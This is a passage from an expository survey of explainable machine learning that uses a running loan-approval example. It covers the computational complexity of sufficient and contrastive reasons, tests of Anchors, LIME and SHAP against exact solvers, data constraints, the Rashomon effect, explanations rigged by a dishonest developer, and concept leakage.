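An object's values on S therefore determine its class. In the loan model, the smallest such set is {E, D, H}.

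The set lists attributes without their values and refers to no particular class, unlike a class-sufficient condition such as "E and no D", which guarantees approval. {E, D, H} does not show whether debt helps or harms an applicant, because a bank with the opposite policy would have the same set. The set does prove that home ownership never affects a decision. An auditor could use the same kind of proof to show that a model never uses an applicant's sex.

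Object A has two minimal sufficient reasons, but a classifier has only one minimal globally sufficient set. Suppose S and T are both globally sufficient, and take two objects x and z that agree on the attributes S and T share. Build a third object with x's values on S and z's values everywhere else. It agrees with x on S, so it has x's class. It also agrees with z on all of T, because x and z agree on the shared attributes, so it has z's class. Hence x and z have the same class, and the shared attributes are sufficient. If S and T were different minimal sets, each would therefore contain a smaller sufficient set, which contradicts their minimality.

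The proof holds only if the third object exists. The table of five applicants in the third section lacked some combinations of values, so it had two minimal sets, {D, E} and {D, H, O}, while the table of all sixteen applicants had only one.

A single object can have a huge number of minimal reasons. Suppose a model approves anyone with at least ten of twenty desirable properties. For an applicant with all twenty, any ten form a minimal reason, so there are 184,756 of them. With n properties and a threshold of half, the number grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ. The model has only one minimal globally sufficient set, but that set contains all twenty attributes, so the reader learns very little from it.

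Because the set is unique, finding it takes less computation. An attribute belongs to the set exactly when changing it alone alters the class of at least one object, so we can test each attribute separately. The deletion algorithm from the second section, applied to the whole classifier, returns the same set whatever order it tries the attributes in, whereas for A the order determined which reason it found.

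Bassan and colleagues overlook this in an example in their 2024 paper. They imagine a classifier whose contrastive reasons, over all objects, are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and give {2, 4} as the smallest globally sufficient set because it shares an attribute with each reason. But {1, 4} does too, which would contradict uniqueness. No classifier can have exactly these contrastive reasons. If changing attributes 1 and 2 together alters an object's class but changing 1 alone does not, then {2} is a contrastive reason for the object in which 1 has already changed.

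### Why the order reverses between models

The table gives the complexity of checking whether a set is sufficient and of finding a smallest sufficient set. Decision diagrams here are graphs that test each attribute at most once on any path. Decision trees are a special case.

| Model | Check a set, one object | Check a set, whole classifier | Smallest set, one object | Smallest set, whole classifier |
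|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Neural networks (ReLU) | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Linear models | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |

In a linear model, we know how much each of an object's values contributes. Suppose a model gives 4 points for a job, 3 for a good credit history and 2 for a home, and approves applicants with at least 5. To find a smallest reason for an applicant with all three, we add the contributions from largest to smallest until the total reaches the threshold. The job alone gives only 4 points, but the job and the credit history give 7, so together they are a smallest reason.

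To explain the whole model, we have to find out whether an attribute ever changes the class. Suppose home ownership gives 1 point and four other attributes give 4, 6, 10 and 14. Home ownership matters only if some combination of the others falls exactly one point short of the threshold. If the threshold is 11, this happens at 4 + 6 = 10. If the threshold is 13, home ownership never matters, because no combination gives 12. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so for a scorecard with small whole-number points a program can list every possible total.

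For a decision tree, it is enough to compare each path to approval with each path to rejection. The first loan tree from the fourth section gives four pairs:

| Path to approval | Path to rejection | Attributes that conflict |
|---|---|---|
| D, H | D, no H | H |
| D, H | no D, no E | D |
| no D, E | D, no H | D |
| no D, E | no D, no E | E |

A set is globally sufficient if it contains at least one attribute from each row, so this tree requires all of E, D and H. In a larger tree, a row may list several attributes. But because the minimal sufficient set is unique, we can still find the smallest set by dropping unneeded attributes in any order. For a single object, dropping one attribute may rule out a shorter reason, so finding the shortest reason can require comparing exponentially many sets.

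Neural networks add a second difficulty, since checking even one set of attributes is coNP-complete. Finding a smallest reason for one object combines this check with a search over exponentially many sets. Finding one for the whole network takes only one check per attribute, or 784 solver calls for a network with 784 input pixels.

This advantage disappears if any minimal reason for a network's decision will do, rather than the smallest one. The deletion algorithm finds a minimal reason for a single object with the same number of solver calls. Each call should also be easier, because the solver searches for one object that agrees with the given one, while the global check searches for a pair of objects.

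Whether one object or all objects are harder to handle depends on the question. An attribute is redundant for an object if no minimal sufficient reason contains it, and necessary if every one does. For neural networks, redundancy is harder to decide for one object (Π₂ᵖ-complete) than for all objects (coNP-complete). Necessity is coNP-complete to decide for all objects but easy for one, because we can change the attribute and see whether the class changes. Counting how many objects keep their class when some attributes stay fixed is equally hard in the local and global cases. It takes polynomial time for decision diagrams and is #P-complete for linear models and neural networks.

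### Conditions for one class

Globally sufficient sets are easy to find for trees partly because they leave out the values. Adding values and a target class changes the results. In 2025 and 2026, Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro analysed the necessary and sufficient conditions introduced in the third section, which can include equalities between attributes:

| Model | Check a necessary condition | Check a sufficient condition | Check that a necessary condition is minimal | Check that a sufficient condition is maximal by inclusion |
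|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | in coNP |
| Decision diagrams | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Neural networks (ReLU) | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Dᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

Dᵖ contains problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question. In this table, sufficiency is always at least as hard as necessity, and it is much harder for decision diagrams.

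The difference arises because a conjunction is necessary exactly when each of its parts is, as the third section explained. An algorithm can therefore check each part separately by looking for an approved applicant who violates it. To refute a sufficient condition, it must find a rejected applicant who meets all the parts. A decision diagram may treat several copies of the same fact as separate attributes, and equalities can force those copies to agree. In 2026, Calautti and colleagues used this to encode arbitrary logical puzzles. Without equalities, checking a sufficient condition on a decision diagram is easy, because an algorithm can follow the permitted branches and see whether any leads to another class.

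Finding a minimal necessary condition is also simple. The 2025 method of Calautti and colleagues starts with an empty condition and adds every literal that all members of the class satisfy. The loan model has twenty possible literals, of which eight fix a value and twelve compare two attributes. Each of them fails for at least one member of the class, which confirms that the minimal condition is empty. With 30 attributes there would be 930 literals, which is manageable if a solver can check each one quickly. A maximal sufficient condition can't be found by testing literals separately, because its parts need not be sufficient on their own.

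For a linear model, the difficulty of checking a global explanation depends on how we define one. Checking a class-sufficient condition is easy, because we can give every free attribute its least favourable value and see whether the total still reaches the threshold. Checking a globally sufficient set is coNP-complete, because it involves searching for totals close to the threshold. Researchers use the name "global sufficient reason" for both.

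### When part of the problem is small

A hard problem may become manageable if some part of it is small. Parameterized complexity measures running time in terms of both the size n of the whole input and a quantity k, such as the length of the explanation. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in time f(k) × nᶜ, where the exponent c does not depend on k. Trying every set of up to k attributes does not achieve such a running time. With 100 attributes, there are about 79 million sets of up to five attributes and 19 trillion of up to ten.

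*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* applies this analysis to trees, rules and ensembles, with these main results:

- **Single trees.** Finding a smallest contrastive reason takes polynomial time. For a smallest sufficient reason or a shortest class-sufficient conjunction, trying every small set works, but there is probably no fixed-parameter algorithm based on length.
- **Decision lists and rule sets.** Even finding some minimal sufficient reason is hard, and limiting the rules to a few conditions each does not remove the difficulty. The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable if the number of rules is small. A smallest contrastive reason takes time proportional to aᵏ times the square of the model's size, where a is the length of the longest rule and k the number of attributes to change.
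- **Voting ensembles of trees.** The problems are fixed-parameter tractable if the number of trees and their size are both small. Limiting only one of these is not enough.

Lists are harder to explain than trees because it can be hard to tell whether a list ever returns a second class. If it never does, the empty set is a sufficient reason for every object, so an algorithm that finds minimal reasons would also detect whether the list returns only one class. For a tree without contradictory paths, the leaves show whether it returns more than one class.

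One way to explain an ensemble is to merge its trees into a single tree and explain that. Merging three trees with ten leaves each gives a tree with up to 1,000 leaves, but merging a hundred such trees could give one with 10¹⁰⁰. The results for small ensembles are therefore of little use for a typical random forest.

The global conjunctions in this analysis specify attribute values, so each one is a sufficient condition for a class. Finding a shortest such conjunction is hard even for a single tree, while finding the smallest globally sufficient set of attributes is easy. Global explanations of trees are therefore easier to find than local ones only under some definitions of "global".

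### Allowing exceptions

A globally sufficient set must include every attribute that matters to even one object, so for a large model it may contain almost all of them. A relaxed version measures how well a set K determines the class on average:

relevance(K) = Pr( κ(x) = κ(z) ),

where x is a random object from the population and z is a random object with the same values on K. In the evenly mixed loan population, the values are:

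| Known attributes | Global relevance |
|---|---|
| None, D, or O | 50% |
| E, or H | 62.5% |
| Any two of E, D and H | 75% |
| E, D and H | 100% |

For example, the model approves 75% of employed applicants, so two random employed applicants have the same class with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. The probability is the same for applicants without a job. This relevance of 62.5% is different from the fidelity of the employment surrogate in the first section, which is 75% because the surrogate always predicts the more common class in each group.

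Once exceptions are allowed, the minimal set may no longer be unique. With a threshold of 75%, the loan model has three minimal sets: {E, D}, {E, H} and {D, H}. Bassan and colleagues proved in 2026 that a model can have exponentially many.

However, relevance over the whole population never falls when we add an attribute, while the reason for a single object's class can get worse. As the second section showed, this happens when we add "no debt" to A's good credit history. Adding the debt attribute to credit history still raises relevance from 62.5% to 75%, because the gains for applicants with debt outweigh the losses for people like A.

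A greedy deletion algorithm can therefore find a minimal set of attributes for any threshold. It starts with all attributes and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers relevance least, as long as relevance stays above the threshold. This takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent attributes and, if the population is a finite dataset, for any model that runs quickly. The corresponding problems for one object are NP-hard for decision trees and, on finite datasets, for neural networks and tree ensembles.

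Finding a smallest set of attributes is harder. For the whole classifier, a greedy method that adds attributes comes within a constant factor of the smallest size if the dataset is fixed and the attributes are independent. The factor depends on the dataset and on how strongly the attributes interact. For one decision, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one object.

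Part of this advantage comes from using a dataset. An algorithm can run even a huge network on every row of a table, but the result applies only to that table. {D, E} has a relevance of 100% in the five-applicant table, but only 75% among all sixteen possible applicants because it leaves out credit history.

### Finding a small set from queries

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, consider all possible objects instead of a table. The user chooses a maximum size k, and the method looks for the most relevant set of at most k attributes. It needs only the classifier's answers to queries and uses Fourier analysis, which rewrites a function as a weighted sum of simple terms.

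To see this for the loan model, write +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no" in the attributes e, d and h, and +1 for approval and −1 for rejection. The model becomes

class = ½e + ½h + ½dh − ½de.

For A, who has e = 1, d = −1 and h = 1, the sum is ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, which means approval. The squares of the weights always add up to 1, and relevance follows directly from them:

relevance(K) = ½ × (1 + the sum of the squared weights of terms that use only attributes in K).

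{D, H} contains the terms ½h and ½dh, so its relevance is ½ × (1 + ¼ + ¼) = 75%, as in the table. Debt has no term of its own and affects the class only through its products with the other two attributes, so you learn nothing about the class from knowing just that someone has debt.

With many attributes, there are too many terms to compute them all, so the method searches for the large ones in groups. It divides the terms by whether they contain the first attribute, then the second, and so on. To estimate a group's total squared weight, it queries pairs of objects that share their values on all the attributes it has not yet considered. It discards groups with little weight. Because the squares add up to 1, only a limited number of groups can remain at each step. It then drops attributes that appear only in weak terms and tries every set of up to k of the remaining ones.

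With high probability, the result is within a chosen error ε of the best possible relevance. For fixed k and ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of attributes, but it grows quickly with k.

Koriche and Bounia compared the Fourier method with a greedy baseline that adds the most helpful attribute at each step and stops when none helps. They first tested both on artificial classifiers in which several attributes matter only in combination, while another helps on its own. The Fourier method found the best set in all 40 runs. In 28 of the 30 runs with at least three attributes to find, the greedy method picked the attribute that helps on its own and then stopped. These classifiers are the worst case for a greedy search, so the results show that it can fail but not how often it does in practice.

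The differences were smaller for neural networks trained on nine public datasets with 8 to 20 attributes. Koriche and Bounia ran both methods six times for each dataset and each k from 1 to 5. The Fourier method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211. The greedy method's sets fell short of the best relevance by at most 1.8 percentage points, and the Fourier method's by at most 0.4. On the five datasets with reported times, a Fourier run with k = 5 took 4 to 41 minutes, while the greedy method finished in a fraction of a second.

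The Fourier method was more consistent. It returned the same set in all six runs for all 45 combinations of dataset and k, while the greedy method did so for only 24. An auditor who has to defend a result may therefore prefer the Fourier method even though it is slower, but the greedy sets seem good enough for most other purposes.

The theoretical guarantee contributes little to these results. The experiments used an ε of 0.35, which is large given that relevance for two classes ranges only from 50% to 100%, and a hundredth of the samples the proof requires. With about 60 attributes, a run takes several hours and no attribute passes the filter, so the guarantee holds only because ε is larger than any possible improvement.

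The method also assumes that attributes are independent. For a network trained on the COMPAS re-arrest data, the best three attributes were whether a person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25. Their relevance was 86%, but the calculation includes people who are both over 31 and under 25.

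## When is an explanation wrong, or only one of many?

The re-arrest calculation at the end of the last section included people who are both over 31 and under 25. An explanation can go wrong by counting objects that cannot exist or by leaving out objects that can. Testers have to decide which objects an explanation must be right about, and the measured error rates depend heavily on that decision.

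### Rules with unnoticed exceptions

Anchors estimates the precision of a rule from a sample of the classifier's answers. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) checked these estimates against exact counts. They trained binarized neural networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1, on data about incomes, loans and released prisoners. A logical formula can express such a network exactly, so a program can count the objects that fit a rule and find the share of them that gets the predicted class.

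For 300 objects from each dataset, Anchors reported an average precision of about 99%. The precision found by counting was on average 34 percentage points lower for incomes, 25 for re-arrest and 13 for loans. The counting program gives approximate counts, but its usual error of a few percent is too small to explain these gaps. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only objects that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining attributes, the gaps shrank to 20, 21 and 8 points.

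Some of the difference comes from using different populations. The count gives every combination of values equal weight, while Anchors samples from a distribution based on the data. As the first section showed, such a change can raise a rule's precision from 75% to 95%. The 99% from Anchors could therefore be correct for the population it samples, but a user who sees only that figure cannot tell which population it applies to.

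A stricter test is to search for a single object that fits the explanation but gets another class. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used a solver to run this test on boosted trees trained on five datasets. Ignatiev (2020), in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, added figures for SHAP. The last two columns give the average number of attributes in the Anchors rules before and after the solver corrected them.

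| Dataset | Anchors: share with exceptions | LIME: share with exceptions | SHAP: share with exceptions | Length, Anchors | Length, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 61.3% | 70.7% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Re-arrest (North Carolina) | 99.4% | 94.1% | 85.9% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 60.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 63.0% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

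The lengths suggest why the error rates differ so much. For lending, one or two attributes usually determine the class, and Anchors finds them. For German credit, an exact reason needs about nine attributes, but Anchors stops at two.

The figures for LIME and SHAP need more caution, because these methods score attributes without guaranteeing that any set of them is sufficient. The researchers had to convert the scores into sets, and for LIME they asked for as many attributes as an exact reason contained. A failure therefore shows that a reader should not assume the highest-scoring attributes are sufficient.

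One example is a model that sorts animals into seven classes. Anchors gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins" to explain why the model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. A toad also fits this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model has one tiny tree per class, and none of the trees tests hair or teeth, so half of the rule refers to attributes the model never uses.

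The corrected reason is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". It leaves out venom, the only attribute in the tree for reptiles. With these six values fixed, every other class scores so low that "reptile" has the highest score even without venom. Replacing "a tail" with "venomous" gives another exact reason.

Ignatiev and colleagues correct a rule with the deletion algorithm from the second section, but try to drop the attributes outside the rule first. This order tends to keep the original conditions, though it doesn't guarantee the smallest change. The correction took less than half a second on average for four datasets and about eight seconds for German credit.

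*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reported similar results for images. It tested Anchors and another sampling method, SIS, on 100 images from each of three datasets. At most 25% of the explanations were sufficient, even though the test let the remaining pixels vary only within a limited range. For Anchors, the share was 3% on small colour photographs and 17% on traffic signs.

Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the exact method took two minutes for handwritten digits and almost three hours for traffic signs. These times were still a 36% to 56% improvement on the standard exact method. The improvement comes from merging neurons to form a smaller network, whose outputs are ranges that contain the original outputs. If the predicted class scores highest throughout these ranges, the explanation also holds for the original network. If it doesn't, the program tests the apparent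 counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample is spurious, the program splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check.

Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, concludes that methods that ignore the model's structure can mislead people by overlooking critical attributes. The results support this conclusion for anyone who needs a guarantee. They don't show that Anchors falls short of what Ribeiro and colleagues claim for it, because they put "sufficient" in quotation marks and claim only that an explanation holds with high probability near the object. Ignatiev also acknowledges that the negative results assume an explanation must hold over the entire feature space.

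### Reasons that hold only in the data

One way to narrow the requirement is to check an explanation only against a set of known objects T, such as the training data. A set S of attributes is then sufficient for the class of v if

for every x in T: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) note that explaining from a dataset fits the way models learn, since training also uses a dataset rather than the whole feature space. With m objects and n attributes, checking a set takes time proportional to mn, and finding a minimal one takes time proportional to mn², whatever the classifier. The check is coNP-complete over the whole feature space.

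Suppose that T contains these four applicants, all of whom own a home:

| Applicant | Stable employment (E) | Existing debt (D) | Good credit history (H) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | approve |
| T1 | no | yes | yes | approve |
| T2 | no | no | yes | reject |
| T3 | no | yes | no | reject |

Only A has a job, so {E} is sufficient for A's approval in this table, and it is the only minimal reason. The model rejects employed applicants who have debt and lack a good credit history, but none are in the table. If one is added, {E} is no longer a reason, although neither A nor the model has changed.

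A's two real reasons, {E, no D} and {E, H}, also pass the check, but an algorithm that looks for minimal reasons discards them in favour of {E}. Any reason that holds for all possible objects also holds in every table. A table can therefore refute a proposed reason, but it can confirm one only if it contains every possible object that fits that reason.

Reasons from a table can also contradict each other. The only minimal reason for T3's rejection is {no H}, because T3 is the only applicant without a good credit history. An employed applicant without a good credit history fits both this reason and A's reason {E}, which are the two rules that violated Coherence in the second section.

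Amgoud and colleagues prove that no explainer can always meet these four requirements: its reasons consist of the object's own values, every object gets a reason, no reason contains a condition that is unnecessary in the table, and reasons for different classes never conflict by fitting the same object. The four applicants are enough to prove this, because A and T3 have only one minimal reason each, and one object could fit both reasons.

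An explainer could avoid conflicts by giving up minimality and returning each applicant's full description, because two different descriptions never fit the same object. But A learns nothing from such an explanation. Amgoud and colleagues look for something in between, a collection of reasons that covers every object in the table without conflicts. For the four applicants, {E, H}, {D, H}, {no E, no D} and {no H} form such a collection. Fitting a simple surrogate to the table and taking all the reasons from it also avoids conflicts, because a single function cannot assign two classes to one object.

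Coherent reasons can still be false. The collection above contains {no H} as a reason for rejection, yet the model approves employed applicants who have neither debt nor a good credit history. An auditor can detect some errors by checking whether the reasons are coherent, but has to check them against the model to find the rest.

### Objects that cannot exist

Exact reasons have the opposite problem, because they also have to hold for combinations of values that no object could have. A solver may reject a short explanation because of a pregnant man or an unmarried husband. If C is a list of constraints that describes which objects are possible, we can restrict the definition:

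for every x in F that satisfies C: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

Suppose nobody without a job has debt, because no lender would have accepted them. The model rejects an applicant who has a good credit history but neither a job (E) nor debt (D). Without this constraint, the only sufficient reason for the rejection is {no E, no D}, but with it, {no E} is enough. The constraint also rules out the absurd advice to go into debt, because an applicant with debt but no job is impossible.

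For other applicants, constraints make contrastive reasons longer. Suppose instead that every homeowner has a job. Applicant A owns a home, so A cannot lose the job and still own the home. The contrastive reason {E} therefore becomes {E, O}, while {D, H} does not change.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured both effects on decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks. They automatically extracted constraints from the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". With these constraints, the shortest sufficient reasons for decision lists trained on the income data fell from 7.5 attributes to 3.7 on average, and the shortest contrastive reasons grew from 1.0 to 1.6. In extreme cases, a sufficient reason shrank from 17 attributes to two, and a contrastive reason grew from one to 15.

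Constraints also give the best defence of the sampling methods. Yu and colleagues repeated the search for exceptions across 62 versions of 24 datasets, with and without ruling out impossible objects. The table gives the share of explanations that were correct:

| Method | Decision lists: without → with constraints | Boosted trees: without → with constraints | Binarized networks: without → with constraints |
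|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |

Many of the exceptions in the earlier studies were therefore objects that would probably never occur. SHAP's figures were also high partly because the test used every attribute whose score favoured the decision, as it did for LIME, and a longer list is more likely to be sufficient. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained attributes that the solver could remove. More than a quarter of the Anchors rules still had exceptions. One was the pit viper rule, and no realistic constraint could exclude its exception, the toad, because toads are real animals.

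The new guarantee depends on the constraints being correct. Each constraint that Yu and colleagues extracted fitted its source data perfectly, and on average the constraints held for about 99% of other test cases. But each dataset had almost 2,000 constraints, so there may be many people who break at least one. Their program therefore lists the constraints that each explanation relies on, so that a person can reject an explanation that depends on a doubtful constraint.

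A wrong constraint could also hide the oddest part of the loan policy. If an auditor assumes that nobody without a job has debt, "D and H" no longer shows that the model approves some unemployed applicants because they are in debt. The model will still approve such an applicant if one applies, and the auditor's description will not have shown that it would.

Constraints can add attributes that the model ignores to sufficient reasons. If every homeowner has a job, A's owning a home implies having a job, so {O, no D} and {O, H} become sufficient reasons too. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such reasons superfluous and remove them by comparing which possible objects each reason covers. {E, no D} covers everyone that {O, no D} covers, as well as some employed people without a home, so only {E, no D} remains.

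Their method can greatly shorten a list of reasons. Suppose a bank's file contains twenty desirable properties and a summary field that says "yes" exactly when at least ten of them hold. The model reads only the summary. For an applicant with all twenty properties, any ten form a sufficient reason under this constraint, so there are again 184,756 such reasons, besides the summary itself. The method keeps only the summary, because it covers more applicants than any set of ten properties.

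Coverage does not always identify which attributes the model uses. If homeowners and people with jobs were the same group, {E, no D} and {O, no D} would cover the same applicants, and only inspecting the model could show that it uses employment. Finding a reason with the largest coverage is also much harder than finding an ordinary one. Cooper and Amgoud propose working from a sample to save time, but this loses coherence again.

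### Many correct answers

A correct explanation can leave out most of the sufficient reasons for a classification. The lending applicants in the fourth section had a median of 459 trillion such reasons each. A person who receives one of them learns that it was enough for the decision, but may wrongly infer that the attributes it omits were irrelevant. The attributes shared by all the reasons give a safer short answer, but for A the only one is employment, which is not sufficient by itself.

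Explanations can also differ because many models may fit the same data equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of thirty attributes for a regression, and Breiman pointed out that several of the resulting models may predict almost equally well while implying that different attributes matter.

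The five applicants in the third section's table illustrate this. Three quite different policies classify all five correctly:

| Policy for approval | Sufficient reasons for A |
|---|---|
| The loan model: (E and no D) or (D and H) | {E, no D} and {E, H} |
| Exactly one of E and D | {E, no D} |
| O or (D and H) | {O} |

Each explanation is exact for its own model. If the bank had happened to train the last model, A would correctly learn that owning a home was enough. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the data show that home ownership is what makes a good borrower.

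The choice of model can also change the decision. In 2020, Charles Marx and colleagues examined linear classifiers for the COMPAS re-arrest data. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one could classify more than 17% of people differently. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on the choice among nearly equally accurate models.

One response is to study all the good models together. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed reporting the highest and lowest importance that an attribute has in any of them. A narrow range well above zero suggests that good predictions require the attribute. This helps a researcher who wants to learn about borrowers, but A needs an explanation of the particular model that made the decision.

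Different methods can also disagree about the same model. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In the 2025 comparison in the sixth section, the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP for a digit classifier did not overlap at all.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they calculate different quantities. For A, LIME can rate employment and credit history equally, SHAP rates employment three times as high as credit history, and the sufficient reason {E, no D} includes an attribute that both LIME and SHAP rate at zero. All three results are correct, but choosing between them is arbitrary unless the data scientist first decides which quantity matters.

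*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that developers can control how much disagreement remains. This could make models easier to explain consistently, but it changes the model and doesn't show which explanation of the original was right. Two methods can also agree on a misleading answer. In the loan model, for example, LIME and SHAP both give A's lack of debt a score of zero.

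### Explanations that someone has rigged

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can also cause such errors on purpose. LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial objects, many of which look unlike real ones. A dishonest developer can train a detector for these objects and build a model that discriminates against real people but behaves harmlessly whenever the detector flags a query as artificial.

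Suppose a bank's application form includes both age and date of birth. When the two match, the bank's model approves men and rejects women. When they don't, it approves anyone with a job. The two nearly always match in real applications, but an explanation method that changes values independently will mostly produce mismatches. Its explanation will then emphasise employment, although the model decides nearly every real application by sex.

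Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided by race or gender on real records but made LIME and SHAP explain the decisions by harmless attributes. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. The detector relies on the difference between real and artificial objects, so sampling more realistic objects would make detection harder.

This deception does not work against a solver with access to the whole model. For an employed man whose age and date of birth match, the solver would find that employment is not sufficient, because the model rejects an employed woman with matching entries. Every exact reason for his approval includes his sex. If an exact reason leaves out sex, changing the recorded sex alone would not have changed the decision. But such a reason does not rule out that the model uses a substitute for sex, such as an occupation held mostly by women, or that the bank gave the auditor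 a different model from the one it uses.

### What importance scores cannot reveal

Even scores computed in good faith have limits. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved impossibility theorems for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an object add up to the difference between the model's output for that object and the model's average output. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

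The theorems also assume that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the object and differently elsewhere, as neural networks can. Under these assumptions, using a score to infer how the model behaves near the object can be no better than guessing at random. Any rule for reading the scores that detects a certain behaviour in some share of the cases where it is present can also falsely report it in at least the same share of the cases where it is absent.

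A small example shows why. Two models predict the chance of repayment from an applicant's savings, which fall into five equally common levels:

| Savings level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Second model | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Both models have an average output of 0.5 and give an applicant at level 3 an output of 0.75. SHAP therefore gives savings a score of +0.25 in both. Saving more would help this applicant under the first model and harm them under the second. The score compares the applicant with the whole population, so it doesn't show how the output would change at the next level.

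If we knew that the model was linear, the same positive score for above-average savings would show that more savings always help. The theorems are about what can happen when we lack such knowledge, and do not imply that scores are misleading for most models in practice. They also don't cover methods that break one of the conditions, such as the plain gradient, which is not complete and directly measures the effect of a small change.

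Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model about exactly that. In the example, one query at level 4 is enough to tell the two models apart, since the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.5.

Another theorem, published by Hidde Fokkema and colleagues in 2023, shows that no method of scoring attributes can always point people towards a different decision and also give similar people similar scores. Suppose a bank approves people with very low savings, under a support scheme, and people with very high savings, and everyone in between could reach at least one of these groups. A useful score for savings must be negative near the lower group, to point towards lower savings, and positive near the upper group. If the score changes smoothly, it must be zero at some point in between, where it gives no direction to an applicant who could still get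 approved. Showing the applicant both options avoids the problem, because it doesn't combine them into one number.

### Predicates that mean more than their names

A logically correct explanation can still mislead if its predicates don't mean what their names suggest. The concept-based networks in the fifth section express their formulas in predicates such as "has a striped wing", which another network estimates from the pixels. Ciravegna and colleagues give the example of a formula that identifies a wolf by "snow and tree", which would expose a bias in the training photographs, but only if the unit called "snow" responds to snow. If the unit also responds to pale fur, the classifier may be using features of the animal itself.

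Concept leakage occurs when the estimate for a predicate carries extra information that the rest of the network can use. Suppose a network reads loan documents and estimates "good credit history" on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people with a good history, it gives homeowners 0.9 and others 0.7, and a second network approves applicants who score above 0.8. Both estimates round to "yes", so the extracted rule may well be "good credit history, so approve". But the system rejects everyone who doesn't own a home, even though home ownership is not an input to the second network.

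Measuring fidelity would reveal this error, because the rule and the system disagree about people who have a good history but no home. It would not reveal a similar error if the first network gave 0.9 to anyone who has a good history or owns a home, and the second approved everyone with an estimate above 0.5. The rule would then agree with the system on every applicant, but "good credit history" in the rule would mean "good credit history or a home". Only comparing the estimates with the applicants' actual credit histories would show the difference.

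In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage occurs in trained networks: the estimates contained information beyond the named concepts, and the obvious remedies did not remove it completely. Passing on only a rounded yes or no removes the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 in the first loan example, but does not solve the problem in the second. In the same year, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues examined which pixels influenced the estimates and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful for the concept. Even a solver's proof that "striped wing and long beak" guarantees a species would then be about two numbers, and a person would still have to establish what those numbers measure.

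## Which kind of explanation helps people, and for what?

A rejected applicant, a loan officer, a developer and a regulator may want explanations of the same model for different purposes. The right kind of explanation depends more on what people need to find out than on their roles, though dividing them by role is a useful start. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) recommends global explanations for developers who debug or audit a model, and local ones for users who want to know why it made a specific decision.

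### What each use requires

Applicant B from the second section was rejected and differs from A only in having no stable job. If B wants to contest the decision, the sufficient reason {no E, no D} shows which entries in the bank's file to check. If the bank has recorded B's employment wrongly, the contrastive reason {E} shows that correcting the entry would get B approved. Mistakes about B's credit history or home are not worth disputing, because they make no difference to this decision.

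B may instead accept the facts but object to the policy, and to do that B needs to know how the model treats other people. A class description shows, for example, that the bank lends to applicants without a job if they have debt and a good credit history.

A loan officer who wants to predict the model's next output needs an explanation that applies to any applicant. A's reason {E, H} predicts the class of only four of the sixteen possible applicants, while the description "(E and no D) or (D and H)" predicts the class of all sixteen. Average importance scores are also global, but they are much less useful here because banks with opposite policies can have the same averages.

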